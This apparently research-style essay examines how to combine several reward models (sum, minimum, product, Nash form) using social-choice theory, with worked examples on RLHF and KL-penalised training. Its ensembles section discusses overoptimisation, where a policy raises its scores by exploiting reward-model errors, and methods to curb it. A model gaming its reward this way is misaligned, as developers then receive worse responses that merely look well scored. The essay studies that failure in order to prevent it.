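In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers considered whether a planner might prefer leximin to the sum because comparing levels takes less information than comparing gains. They thought this advantage was illusory once any comparison between people was possible. I think the case for the minimum is even weaker for reward models trained on comparisons, because their training data contain at least some information about gains but none about levels.

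Putting every score between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the harm-avoidance scores have gone up by 10 and the developer then passes all the scores through the logistic function. The harm-avoidance scores all come out above 0.9999, while the helpfulness scores become 0.998 for A, 0.953 for B and 0.982 for C. A still has the highest minimum, because applying the same increasing function to all the scores can't change their order.

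The developer could instead rescale each model's scores separately so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes the arbitrary constants but replaces them with another assumption. A and B each come last on one principle and so have a minimum of 0, which leaves C first with 0.33. A score of 0 for avoiding harm now means only that a response is the most harmful of the three, even if all three are safe.

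### Ensembles: several estimates of one quality

Developers also take the minimum over reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. Such a group is called an ensemble, and it is used to reduce overoptimisation, where a policy gets higher and higher scores by exploiting a reward model's errors while its responses get worse. If one model scores a response too highly, another may not, and the minimum uses the lower score.

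Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write down a model of the scores that shows why a common scale is plausible here. After an overall adjustment of scale, reward model $j$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is model $j$'s offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is its error on that response. The quality term has no subscript $j$ because all the models estimate the same quantity. Once we remove the offsets, a lower score is a more pessimistic estimate of $q$, so taking the lowest is a cautious way to combine the estimates.

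If the offsets aren't removed, taking the minimum can stop being cautious. When one model's scores for a prompt are far below the others', the minimum always comes from that model, so the policy can exploit its errors as if it were the only model. Afrin and Shihab note that adjusting the mean and spread of each model's scores across a whole dataset doesn't automatically remove its offsets for individual prompts. Averaging the models' scores avoids the problem because offsets cancel in an average as they do in a sum.

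Early work on taking the minimum paid little attention to whether the rewards share a scale. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, and they describe no step that centres the models' scores. They argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward, a condition that only makes sense if the models and the true reward share a scale.

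Taking the minimum nevertheless worked well in their experiments, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement and a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. When the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward, the average led to overoptimisation but the minimum did not. The final difference in quality was small, however. Responses chosen by the minimum beat those chosen by single reward models 58.3% of the time, against 57.8% for the average. These results suggest the five offsets were fairly close, which is plausible for near-copies of one network, but we can't assume the same of models with less in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the members even more in common by attaching several small output layers to one shared network before taking the minimum.

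Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the offsets directly. They added a small penalty to the loss for each pair of responses that annotators had compared:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on the offset, so the penalty alone determines it. The penalty pushes the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. If a prompt has one labelled pair with a gap of three points, the scores settle near 1.5 and −1.5. Zero is then the midpoint between the scores of the same two responses for every member of the ensemble. Even with this correction, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

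More recent work handles offsets in other ways. Before combining reward models, *DARC* (2026) takes each model's scores for all the candidate responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward models and looks at how much the gap between the scores of accepted and rejected responses varies among them. This variation shows disagreement that different offsets can't explain.

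Rules that subtract a penalty when the models in an ensemble disagree need the same care. Afrin and Shihab show that differences between the models' offsets add to the measured disagreement, so a response can look uncertain when the models differ only in their zero points.

Even when rewards share a common scale, the lowest score can be too high if every reward model in the ensemble makes the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an error led summarisation models trained for factual accuracy to write summaries that were too short. Afrin and Shihab prove that analysing the scores alone can't reveal a shared error of this kind, because the scores would be the same if part of the error were real quality. Hahami and colleagues add that the minimum discards the other models' scores. They consider it appropriate when a developer expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in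 some direction, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary uncertainty.

### Different principles have no shared target

Models of helpfulness and harm avoidance don't estimate the same quality $q$, so centring their scores doesn't make their levels comparable. Suppose annotators compared A with B on both helpfulness and harm avoidance, and the developer applies Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty to both models.

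| | Helpfulness | Avoiding harm | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −1 | **−1** |
| B | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

A now has the higher minimum, although B had it before. When two models disagree about which of two responses is better and we centre each model's scores on the pair's midpoint, each response's minimum is minus half the amount by which it trails on the model that ranks it lower. The response with the larger lead therefore wins, as it would under the sum. A developer who chose the minimum to avoid A's poor score for harm would still get A, and the result would depend on whether a point means the same on both models.

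Centring also removes information that the minimum depends on. If both responses to one prompt give dangerous instructions and both responses to another are harmless, the harm scores centre on zero for both prompts.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free constant. This is an advantage because each model's level then has a meaning. But a 70% chance of being factual isn't necessarily as good as a 70% chance of being non-toxic. Someone still has to judge which levels on the two principles are equally acceptable.

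### Different groups of people

The minimum over groups has the same difficulty. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, wanted to stop a majority's preferences from drowning out a minority's. Their algorithm sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its group. During policy training, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and updates the policy to raise that score. (The minimum is over averages here, rather than over the scores of a single response.)

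Chakraborty and colleagues justify taking the lowest reward by the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. But each group's scores come from its own Bradley-Terry model, so comparing them can't reliably identify the worst-off group. Adding 10 to every score for one group would fit that group's choices equally well, and the algorithm might then never select that group as the worst off, however badly the policy served it.

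The method did help minorities in experiments. On one dataset, with GPT-4 standing in for two groups of users, the trained model beat its starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. With equal numbers from each group, they were 56% and 52%. These results show that training on each group's preferences separately can help, but not that the algorithm chose the worse-served group at each step. *MPO* (2025) raises the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

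*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) has a better basis for comparing groups, because its rewards don't come from Bradley-Terry models. In one of its tasks, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a survey question. The reward for each group, such as the people of one country, measures how closely these probabilities match the answers that a separate model predicts for that group. Each group's reward lies between 0 and 1, where 1 always means a perfect match, so it makes sense to say that the policy matches one group's answers less closely than another's.

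A closer match may not mean that a group is better served. Suppose a question has four answers and the policy gives each a probability of 25%. By cosine similarity, one of the measures Srewa and colleagues use, a group that unanimously chooses one answer gets a reward of 0.5, while a group split evenly between two answers gets 0.71. Taking the minimum would favour the unanimous group even if its members cared much less about the question.

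Srewa and colleagues compare the minimum with averaging and with their own method, APPA, which gives more weight to groups with low past rewards. APPA improved the result for the worst-matched group by up to 28% over averaging, and matched the groups better overall than the minimum in most settings. But its weights depend on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order. A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight. Squaring all the rewards would therefore change the weights, although it would never change which group has the lowest reward.

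## What does multiplying rewards assume?

Which of two responses has the higher product depends on the ratios between their scores. If all the scores are positive, response $y$ beats response $z$ exactly when

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i(y)}{r_i(z)}>1.$$

In the running example, the ratios of C's scores to B's are 4/3 and 5/6, which multiply to 10/9. Changing a model's unit multiplies both of its scores by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The product therefore doesn't require the models' units to be comparable, but each model's scale needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to the scores changes their ratios.

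| Change to the scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | **10** |
| Multiply the harm-avoidance scores by 5 | 30 | 45 | **50** |
| Add 10 to the harm-avoidance scores | **66** | 39 | 50 |
| Take the exponential of every score | **1,097** | 403 | 665 |
| Subtract 4 from every score | −6 | **1** | 0 |

B's score for avoiding harm starts out three times as high as A's. After we add 10 to both harm-avoidance scores, B's is only 18% higher (13 against 11), while A is still twice as helpful, so A moves ahead. Adding any constant above 2 puts A first. Taking exponentials keeps all six scores in the same order but changes their ratios, so a shared ordinal scale isn't enough either.

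When scores are negative, multiplying them can rank a worse response higher. In the last line, B now scores −1 on both models, so its product is 1, the highest. A response that scored −2 on both would get 4 and beat B, although both of its scores are lower.

### Why free units lead to the product

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that for positive scores, separate units leave only one family of rules. Suppose a rule compares two responses using only their own scores, is continuous, and satisfies strong Pareto (a response ranks higher if it gains on one model and loses on none). If the ranking must also survive a separate change of unit on each model, there are positive exponents $w_i$ such that

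$$y\succsim z\iff\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y)^{w_i}\ \ge\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(z)^{w_i}.$$

Economists call this weighted product a Cobb-Douglas function. Adding anonymity makes all the exponents equal, which gives the plain product.

The proof turns the problem into the one we solved for the sum:

1. Replace every score by its natural logarithm. This keeps the order of each model's scores, so the rule is still continuous and still satisfies strong Pareto.
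2. Multiplying a model's scores by $b_i$ adds $\ln b_i$ to their logarithms. A rule that ignores the units of the scores therefore ignores the offsets of the logarithms.
3. With free offsets, only a weighted sum is possible, so the rule ranks responses by $\sum_i w_i \ln r_i$.
4. The exponential of this sum is $\prod_i r_i^{w_i}$, which ranks the responses in the same order.

For A, B and C, the logarithms add up to 1.79, 2.20 and 2.30, which is the order of their products.

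An exponent sets how percentage changes in one score trade off against percentage changes in another. With an exponent of 2 on avoiding harm, a 1% loss in that score cancels out a gain of about 2% in helpfulness. A, B and C then get 6, 27 and 25, so B comes first. If retraining doubles all the harm-avoidance scores, they get 24, 108 and 100, and the order stays the same. With the weighted sum, the developer had to halve the weight after the same doubling to keep the old trade-off. The exponent can stay the same, provided that retraining doesn't move the scores' zero point.

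### Where would the zero come from?

A ratio scale normally comes from combining objects. If we lay two rods end to end, their lengths add up, and any two scales that respect this can differ only in their unit. Nebel explains in *Extensive measurement in social choice* that requiring all the values to be positive is a further assumption. It holds for length, since adding a rod always makes the row longer. Nebel doesn't assume it for well-being, because he finds it hard to think of a conception of well-being for which it would be generally reasonable. For example, adding a painful hour to a pleasant one makes things worse. The same problem arises for helpfulness, since an extra paragraph can make a response less helpful.

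Harm has an obvious zero, no harm at all, but this is the best possible level, and the product needs a zero at the bottom. d'Aspremont and Gevers mention the option of measuring from the best alternative, so that lower numbers are better. Suppose that a perfect score on either model is 7. A then falls short by 1 and 6, B by 4 and 4, and C by 3 and 4.5. If the smallest product of shortfalls wins, A comes first with 6, ahead of C with 13.5 and B with 16. The product favours balanced responses when scores are measured from the bottom, but lopsided ones when they are measured from the top, because near-perfection on one principle then makes the whole product small.

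Using zero on several reward models also involves comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the term "zero comparison" for statements about whether someone's welfare is above, at or below zero. If such statements are meaningful for every reward model, we can say that a response is above zero for helpfulness and below zero for avoiding harm, which compares levels across the two models. d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same point about separate units, with which everyone's worst alternative can still count as zero.

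If two reward models have the same exponent in the product and a response's score on one falls from 1 to 0.01, its score on the other has to rise a hundredfold to compensate. If zero for politeness means "curt" and zero for avoiding harm means "explains how to poison someone", both responses get a product of zero, however well they score on the other models. A developer who uses the product therefore has to judge that the zeros mark equally unacceptable levels. The minimum requires more, because it compares levels all the way up the scale.

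### Scores on both sides of zero

*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) shows that no other continuous rule can satisfactorily handle negative scores while ignoring units. If scores can take any value, the only continuous rules that satisfy weak Pareto are dictatorships, where the ranking follows a single model, and no continuous rule satisfies strong Pareto.

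Changing the units of the two scores can turn (1, −1) into any other pair with a positive first score and a negative second score, but it never changes (0, 0). If the ranking doesn't depend on the units, all such pairs must therefore compare the same way with (0, 0).

- If they rank above it, so does (0.001, −1,000). A trace of helpfulness then outweighs any amount of harm. By continuity, (0, −1,000) can't rank below (0, 0), which violates strong Pareto.
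- If they rank below it, the same argument runs the other way. A trace of harm outweighs any amount of helpfulness, and (1,000, 0) can't rank above (0, 0).
- If they tie with it, (2, −1) and (1, −2) tie with each other, although the first is better on both models.

Even scores of exactly zero are a problem for products. Responses scoring (0, 1) and (0, 2) tie because both products are zero, but strong Pareto requires the second to rank higher. Weymark and Tsui prove that no continuous rule can satisfy strong Pareto if its rankings must stay the same when each score's units are changed separately.

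*Nash social welfare orderings* instead weakens continuity, requiring the ranking to be continuous only while no score changes sign. A developer could then put responses with two positive scores first, ranked by the product of their scores. Responses with two negative scores would go last, ranked by the product of their absolute values, with smaller products higher, so (−1, −1) would correctly beat (−2, −2). The ranking jumps whenever a score crosses zero, which is reasonable if zero separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, but hard to defend if the position of zero is an arbitrary result of training.

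### Measuring from a fallback

John Nash proposed a product in 1950 that needs no zero in the scores themselves. He was studying bargaining, where two people who fail to agree are left with the status quo. In his formula, each person's utility is measured from what they would get in that case. With a fixed fallback response $f$, the version for reward models is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i(y)-r_i(f)\big].$$

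In the Nash form, each model's offset cancels when the fallback's score is subtracted, and each model's unit multiplies the products of all responses by the same number. The Nash form therefore works when models have separate offsets and units, as long as every response scores higher than the fallback on every model. Under the same conditions, a rule that compares two responses using only their own scores has to follow a single model. The Nash form avoids this by also using the fallback's scores, so its ranking depends on which fallback the developer picks.

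| Fallback's scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 9 | **10** |
| (2, −5) | **24** | 8 | 15 |
| (−2, 0.5) | 4 | **12.5** | 12 |
| (3.5, 0) | **2.5** | unranked | 1.25 |

The scores of A, B and C do not change from row to row, but each option can come first. B is unranked in the last row because it is less helpful than the fallback, and Nash's definition does not rank such options, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out.

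This is a serious limitation for a safety-minded developer, who might choose a refusal as the fallback. A refusal could score 0.5 for helpfulness and 5 for avoiding harm, which would leave A, B and C all unranked. Computing the formula anyway would bring back the problem of multiplying two negatives, since a response worse than the fallback on both scores would get a positive product. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses the Nash form to measure how much players lose by acting selfishly in games where every player's gain over the fallback is positive by construction. A language model's gains may not all be positive, because it can usually write something worse than the fallback.

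Every response can be ranked if the fallback is the worst possible response on every principle. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* assumes a worst state that all individuals share, and uses gambles to measure how far other options are above it. Suppose the worst response scores (0, 0). Judging helpfulness alone, an annotator might find B as good as a gamble with a 1/2 chance of A and otherwise the worst response. Judging harm alone, the annotator might find A as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of B and otherwise the worst response. The product then ranks B above A because 1/2 is more than 1/3. These comparisons would give the ratios between scores a meaning that doesn't depend on any unit, although annotators may struggle to make them.

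However, the ranking depends heavily on how bad the worst response is. If it scores −100 for avoiding harm, the gains for A, B and C on that model are 101, 103 and 102.5, which differ by at most about 2%. The products are 606, 309 and 410, so the ranking follows helpfulness. A more dangerous worst response therefore reduces the product's penalty for ordinary harm.

### Multiplying scores learned from comparisons

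Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero and may not even be positive, so their raw product is arbitrary.

Centring two models' scores on the midpoint of each pair makes the problem worse, because both responses in a pair then always get the same product. Each response's scores are the negatives of the other's, and the minus signs cancel when the scores are multiplied. In the earlier example, Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty moved A's scores to (1.5, −1) and B's to (−1.5, 1), so both products are −1.5.

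Some work on learning from comparisons assumes positive utilities. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies an algorithm that learns from several users' choices between pairs of options and aims to maximise the product of their utilities. It justifies the product with a 1979 theorem by Kaneko and Nakamura, listing four conditions: Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity and continuity. But the sum of positive utilities also meets these conditions. To exclude it, we must also require that the ranking not depend on the unit used to measure each user's utility.

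The strength $e^{r}$ is better suited to multiplication because it is always positive and the ratio of two responses' strengths is the odds that annotators prefer the first to the second. But multiplying strengths ranks responses the same way as adding scores, which is why A came first when we took exponentials in the first table. A developer who chose the product to favour balanced responses would therefore get the same lopsided winner as with the sum.

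Multiplying strengths also requires comparable units, as summing scores does. If a harm model's scores become five times as large because its annotators are more consistent, its strengths are raised to the fifth power. The product of strengths then ranks B first, as the sum did after the same change. Strengths have a ratio scale only if we take the size of the annotators' noise as given.

Standard training already multiplies strengths in this way. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the trained policy's probability for a response is proportional to

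$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ controls how far training may move from it. If the reward is a sum, each reward model contributes a factor $e^{\beta r_i}$. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the starting model assigns them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The trained policy then produces A about 51% of the time, C 31% and B 19%.

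A developer who wants the product to differ from the sum needs another source for the zero point. One option is to multiply each response's probabilities of beating a reference response.

### GTAlign: a product of user and model welfare

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the reward $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is a score for the user's welfare and $L$ is a score for the language model's. This reward ranks responses in the same order as the product $UL$.

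A larger language model and some fixed rules grade each response on several components. The two scores are weighted averages of these grades and do not come from a Bradley-Terry fit.

| Component | Weight in $U$ | Weight in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (such as correctness or safety) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Little reasoning for the user to wait through | 0.3 | – |
| Correct format of the reasoning | – | 0.2 |
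| Quality of the reasoning about payoffs | – | 0.2 |

In this method, the model writes down "payoffs" before it answers. These are how well different kinds of reply, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question, would serve the user and itself.

Zero is more meaningful for these scores than for Bradley-Terry scores, because $U=0$ means that a response failed on every component of user welfare. But because a response must fail on all of them to reach zero, the zero offers little protection against wrong answers. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a completely wrong answer that is otherwise perfect gets $U=0.5$ and $L=0.6$, for a reward of 0.55. A correct answer that fails on everything else gets only 0.45. The product prevents high model welfare from making up for zero user welfare, but each score is a weighted sum, so doing well on other components can still make up for a wrong answer.

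The format component also moves the zero of $L$. After training, the model followed the required format almost perfectly on all four test datasets, so nearly every response gets the same 0.2 towards $L$. This constant affects the ranking in a product, although it would cancel in a sum. For example, two responses with $(U,L)$ of (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) tie, but without the 0.2 for format, the first would score 0.20 and the second 0.18.

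Zhu and colleagues argue for the product from "zero-dominance", the requirement that joint welfare be zero whenever either side's welfare is zero. They consider a family of formulas,

$$\Big(\tfrac12U^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

which gives the average at $\rho=1$, approaches $\sqrt{UL}$ as $\rho$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $\rho$ becomes very negative. Zero-dominance excludes positive values of $\rho$. It doesn't single out the product, though, since every negative value passes too, including the harmonic mean at $\rho=-1$. A requirement to ignore separate units would single it out. Zhu and colleagues also want joint welfare to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, which conflicts with zero-dominance when one side is at zero, just as in Weymark and Tsui's result. They add a small constant to the formula for numerical stability, which also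 softens the effect of a zero.

In the experiments, the product did better than an equally weighted linear combination of $U$ and $L$. The table lists results for the product first, then the linear combination. The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported values of $U$ and $L$.

| Test dataset | Joint welfare $\sqrt{UL}$ | Average of $U$ and $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Math | **0.500** / 0.426 | **0.514** / 0.459 |
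| Medium (writing) | **0.590** / 0.554 | **0.609** / 0.589 |
| Ambig-QA (ambiguous questions) | **0.731** / 0.701 | **0.736** / 0.708 |
| WildGuard (safety) | **0.714** / 0.682 | **0.723** / 0.712 |

We would expect a model trained on the product to do well when success is measured by the product. The last column is more surprising, because the linear run was trained to maximise that average and still scored lower on every dataset. Training evidently did not maximise the average, so at least part of the gap reflects how well training worked rather than which trade-off was better. The product may be easier to train on, which would be a practical reason to use it, but chance may also have played a part. Zhu and colleagues list two of their settings for the weights in $U$ twice, and the results on a measure of efficient trade-offs differ by two to three percentage points between the two listings.

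People also rated the GTAlign model's answers higher than those of the starting model (4.15 against 3.46 out of 5), and their ratings correlated strongly with $\sqrt{UL}$. The study didn't include the model trained on the linear combination, so it can't show that people prefer the product's trade-offs.

The instructions the model received during training don't consistently use the product either. The model could assign payoffs from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral, and was told to choose the reply with the highest sum. Because payoffs could be negative, multiplying them would have ranked a reply with a payoff of −2 for each side above one with a payoff of 1 for each side.

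## Does training a policy need more than a ranking of responses?

The social-choice results for the sum, the minimum and the product concern rankings of single responses, while training changes the probability a policy gives each possible response. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties need not lead to a policy with those properties. Training methods differ in how much the resulting policy depends on the values of the combined score, beyond the ranking they give.

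### Picking the best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score. The developer can show that response to the user or, as Meta did for Llama 2, fine-tune the model on responses picked this way. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of ending up with response $y$ when no two responses tie:

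$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a response from the starting model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term covers all cases in which no sample scores higher than $y$, and the second removes those in which every sample scores below it.

When a developer samples several responses and keeps the best, the combined scores affect the outcome only through how they rank the responses. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and the developer keeps the best of four samples, the top-ranked response comes out 80% of the time, the second 19% and the last 1%. Selecting by the sum therefore yields mostly A, by the minimum mostly B, and by the product mostly C. Applying an increasing transformation to the combined score doesn't change these percentages, but the developer still needs comparable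 units to rank responses by the sum and comparable levels to rank them by the minimum.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that comparisons provide more than a ranking of responses. They therefore judge a reward model by how often it orders two typical responses correctly, and a policy by how often its responses beat the starting model's. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal by that standard. They also show that a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a large loss in average true reward, which this standard does not measure.

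### Averaging over responses

Reinforcement learning raises the average combined score of a policy's responses. If a policy could put all its probability on one response per prompt, maximising this average would again require knowing only which response ranks highest. But training has to compare policies that mix good and bad responses, and a change that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

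Suppose one policy writes two responses equally often, one with a lowest score of 1 and one with a lowest score of 4. Another policy always writes a response with a lowest score of 2.4.

| | Mixed policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum, original scores | **2.5** | 2.4 |
| Average minimum, square roots of all scores | 1.5 | **1.55** |

Taking square roots keeps the three responses in the same order but reverses the order of the two policies. The minimum was attractive mainly because it needed only a common ordinal scale, but once training averages the minimum, the sizes of the gaps also matter.

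Only the offset and unit of the combined score are arbitrary, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about average reward. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the general result, for all lotteries, in 1947. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply it to reward learning in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They conclude that error-free comparisons, which reveal only an order, are not enough when outcomes are random.

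With the minimum, the result also depends on whether we average first or take the lowest score first. A policy that writes equal numbers of responses scoring (6, 1) and (1, 6) has an average minimum of 1, because every response scores 1 on one principle. Its average score is 3.5 on both models, so the minimum of its averages is 3.5. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm for groups of users compares averages, so it would treat this policy as balanced. With the sum, both orders give 7.

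### What the KL penalty adds

Write $R(y)$ for the combined score and $1/\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty, so that a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model. (Many papers call the weight itself $\beta$ and divide by it where the formulas here multiply.) For one prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\frac1\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

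The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the starting model. The last section used a formula for the best policy. To derive it, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $R(y)=\frac1\beta\big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+\log Z\big]$. If we substitute this into the objective, the starting model's probabilities cancel and we get

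$$\frac1\beta\Big[\log Z-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\Big].$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, and $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. The formula is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it with the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and with work in control theory, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

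Adding a constant $c$ to every combined score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z$ by $e^{\beta c}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any constant that depends only on the prompt.

The unit of the reward affects which policy is best. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, the best policy stays the same if we rescale the reward and the weight of the penalty by the same factor. Doubling only the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty. In the last section's example, doubling all the scores raises A's share under the sum from about 51% to 67%.

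Skalse and colleagues prove the same difference in a more general setting. Preferences between lotteries do not determine the unit of the reward, but a policy trained with an entropy bonus (in effect, a KL penalty for departing from random choice) depends on that unit.

A unit that varies between prompts acts like a separate $\beta$ for each prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for a penalty that varies in this way, and the formula is the usual one with each prompt's own weight in place of $\beta$. If a reward model spreads its scores more widely on medical questions than on legal ones, training therefore moves the policy further on medical questions, whether or not the differences there matter more.

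### The three rules under the penalty

We apply the formula to each rule, again with a starting model that writes A, B and C equally often and $\beta=1$. Each change of scale in this table keeps the same ranking of the three responses under the rule it is applied to.

| Combined score | Change of scale | Share of A / B / C before | Share of A / B / C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Harm-avoidance scores × 1.2 | 51% / 19% / 31% | 42% / 23% / 35% |
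| Minimum | Square root of every score | 8% / 57% / 35% | 21% / 43% / 37% |
| Product | Harm-avoidance scores × 5 | 1% / 27% / 72% | 0% / 1% / 99% |
| Logarithm of the product | Harm-avoidance scores × 5 | 24% / 36% / 40% | 24% / 36% / 40% |

With the sum, a separate offset for each model and prompt does no harm, because the offsets add up to one constant per prompt and cancel. If both models' units change by the same factor, the developer can correct for it by changing $\beta$. A change in only one model's unit matters more than it did for single responses, where multiplying the harm-avoidance scores by any factor below 4/3 left the sum's ranking intact. Multiplying them by 1.2 already shifts the policy, and no value of $\beta$ restores it, because $\beta$ can't change the ratio of A's lead over B to its lead over C, which rises from 2 to 3.

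Changing $\beta$ can't undo the effect of the square roots under the minimum either, since they turn B's lead over A from 4 times its lead over C into almost 5 times. The two models' scores need a shared unit and a shared offset. The shared offset can differ between prompts, because adding the same constant to both models' scores adds it to the minimum too, and it then cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. Offsets that differ between the models are still as damaging as before.

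With the product, multiplying the harm-avoidance scores by 5 multiplies every combined score by 5. The ranking stays the same, but the reward now counts five times as much relative to the penalty. This is easier to correct than a change in one model's unit under the sum, because dividing $\beta$ by 5 restores the old policy exactly. Beirami and colleagues say it is customary to compare training methods by plotting reward or win rate against the KL divergence, and a developer who does this for many values of $\beta$ would get the same curve in either unit. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't work if the unit changes by different factors on different prompts, since one $\beta$ can't correct all of them.

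Taking the logarithm of the product avoids the problem. Multiplying the harm-avoidance scores by 5 adds $\log 5$ to every combined score, and this constant drops out even if the factor differs between prompts. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n r_i(y)\Big)^{\beta},$$

so at $\beta=1$ the shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 9 : 10, their products.

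The product and its logarithm rank single responses identically but lead to different policies. Suppose one policy writes responses with products of 1 and 25 equally often, and another always writes a response with a product of 9. The first has the higher average product (13 against 9), but the second has the higher average logarithm (2.20 against 1.61). Training on the logarithm also gives no probability to a response with a score of zero on any model, whatever the value of $\beta$. With the raw product and $\beta=0.1$, the same response would still be 37% as likely as C. A developer who wants a complete failure on one principle to exclude a response should therefore train on the logarithm, provided that zero marks a complete failure.

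GTAlign's $\sqrt{UL}$ ranks single responses the same way as the product $UL$, but under a KL penalty the two give different policies. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to design molecules, with the geometric mean of several scores as the reward and a KL penalty, and justifies the mean as a smooth approximation of the minimum. We can't determine how close that approximation is in training from the ranking alone. In the running example, the policy trained on the geometric mean produces A 21% of the time, B 36% and C 43%, while the minimum favours B.

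*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* shows how much the choice of transformation can matter for a single reward model. Suppose two responses beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw Bradley-Terry scores with $\beta=1$ multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10, while training on the logarithms of the two win probabilities multiplies it by only 1.01. Adding such logarithms over several reward models gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If judgements on the different principles are independent, training on this sum with $\beta=1$ produces the same distribution of responses as sampling from the starting model and keeping only those judged good on every principle.

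### Training on ranks alone

A developer who trusts only the ranking can still use a KL penalty by replacing each combined score with a rank. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) give each response the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half. They estimate this share from 100 samples per prompt. Increasing transformations of the score don't change the share, so the minimum could again use a common ordinal scale. In the running example, B, C and A would get 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17, with or without square roots.

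In Balashankar and colleagues' experiments with single reward models, policies trained on these shares won more often at a given KL divergence than policies trained with other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On summaries, they won about equally often. A larger model judged the comparisons. The ranks may have helped partly by evening out differences between prompts. When the team scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied between prompts.

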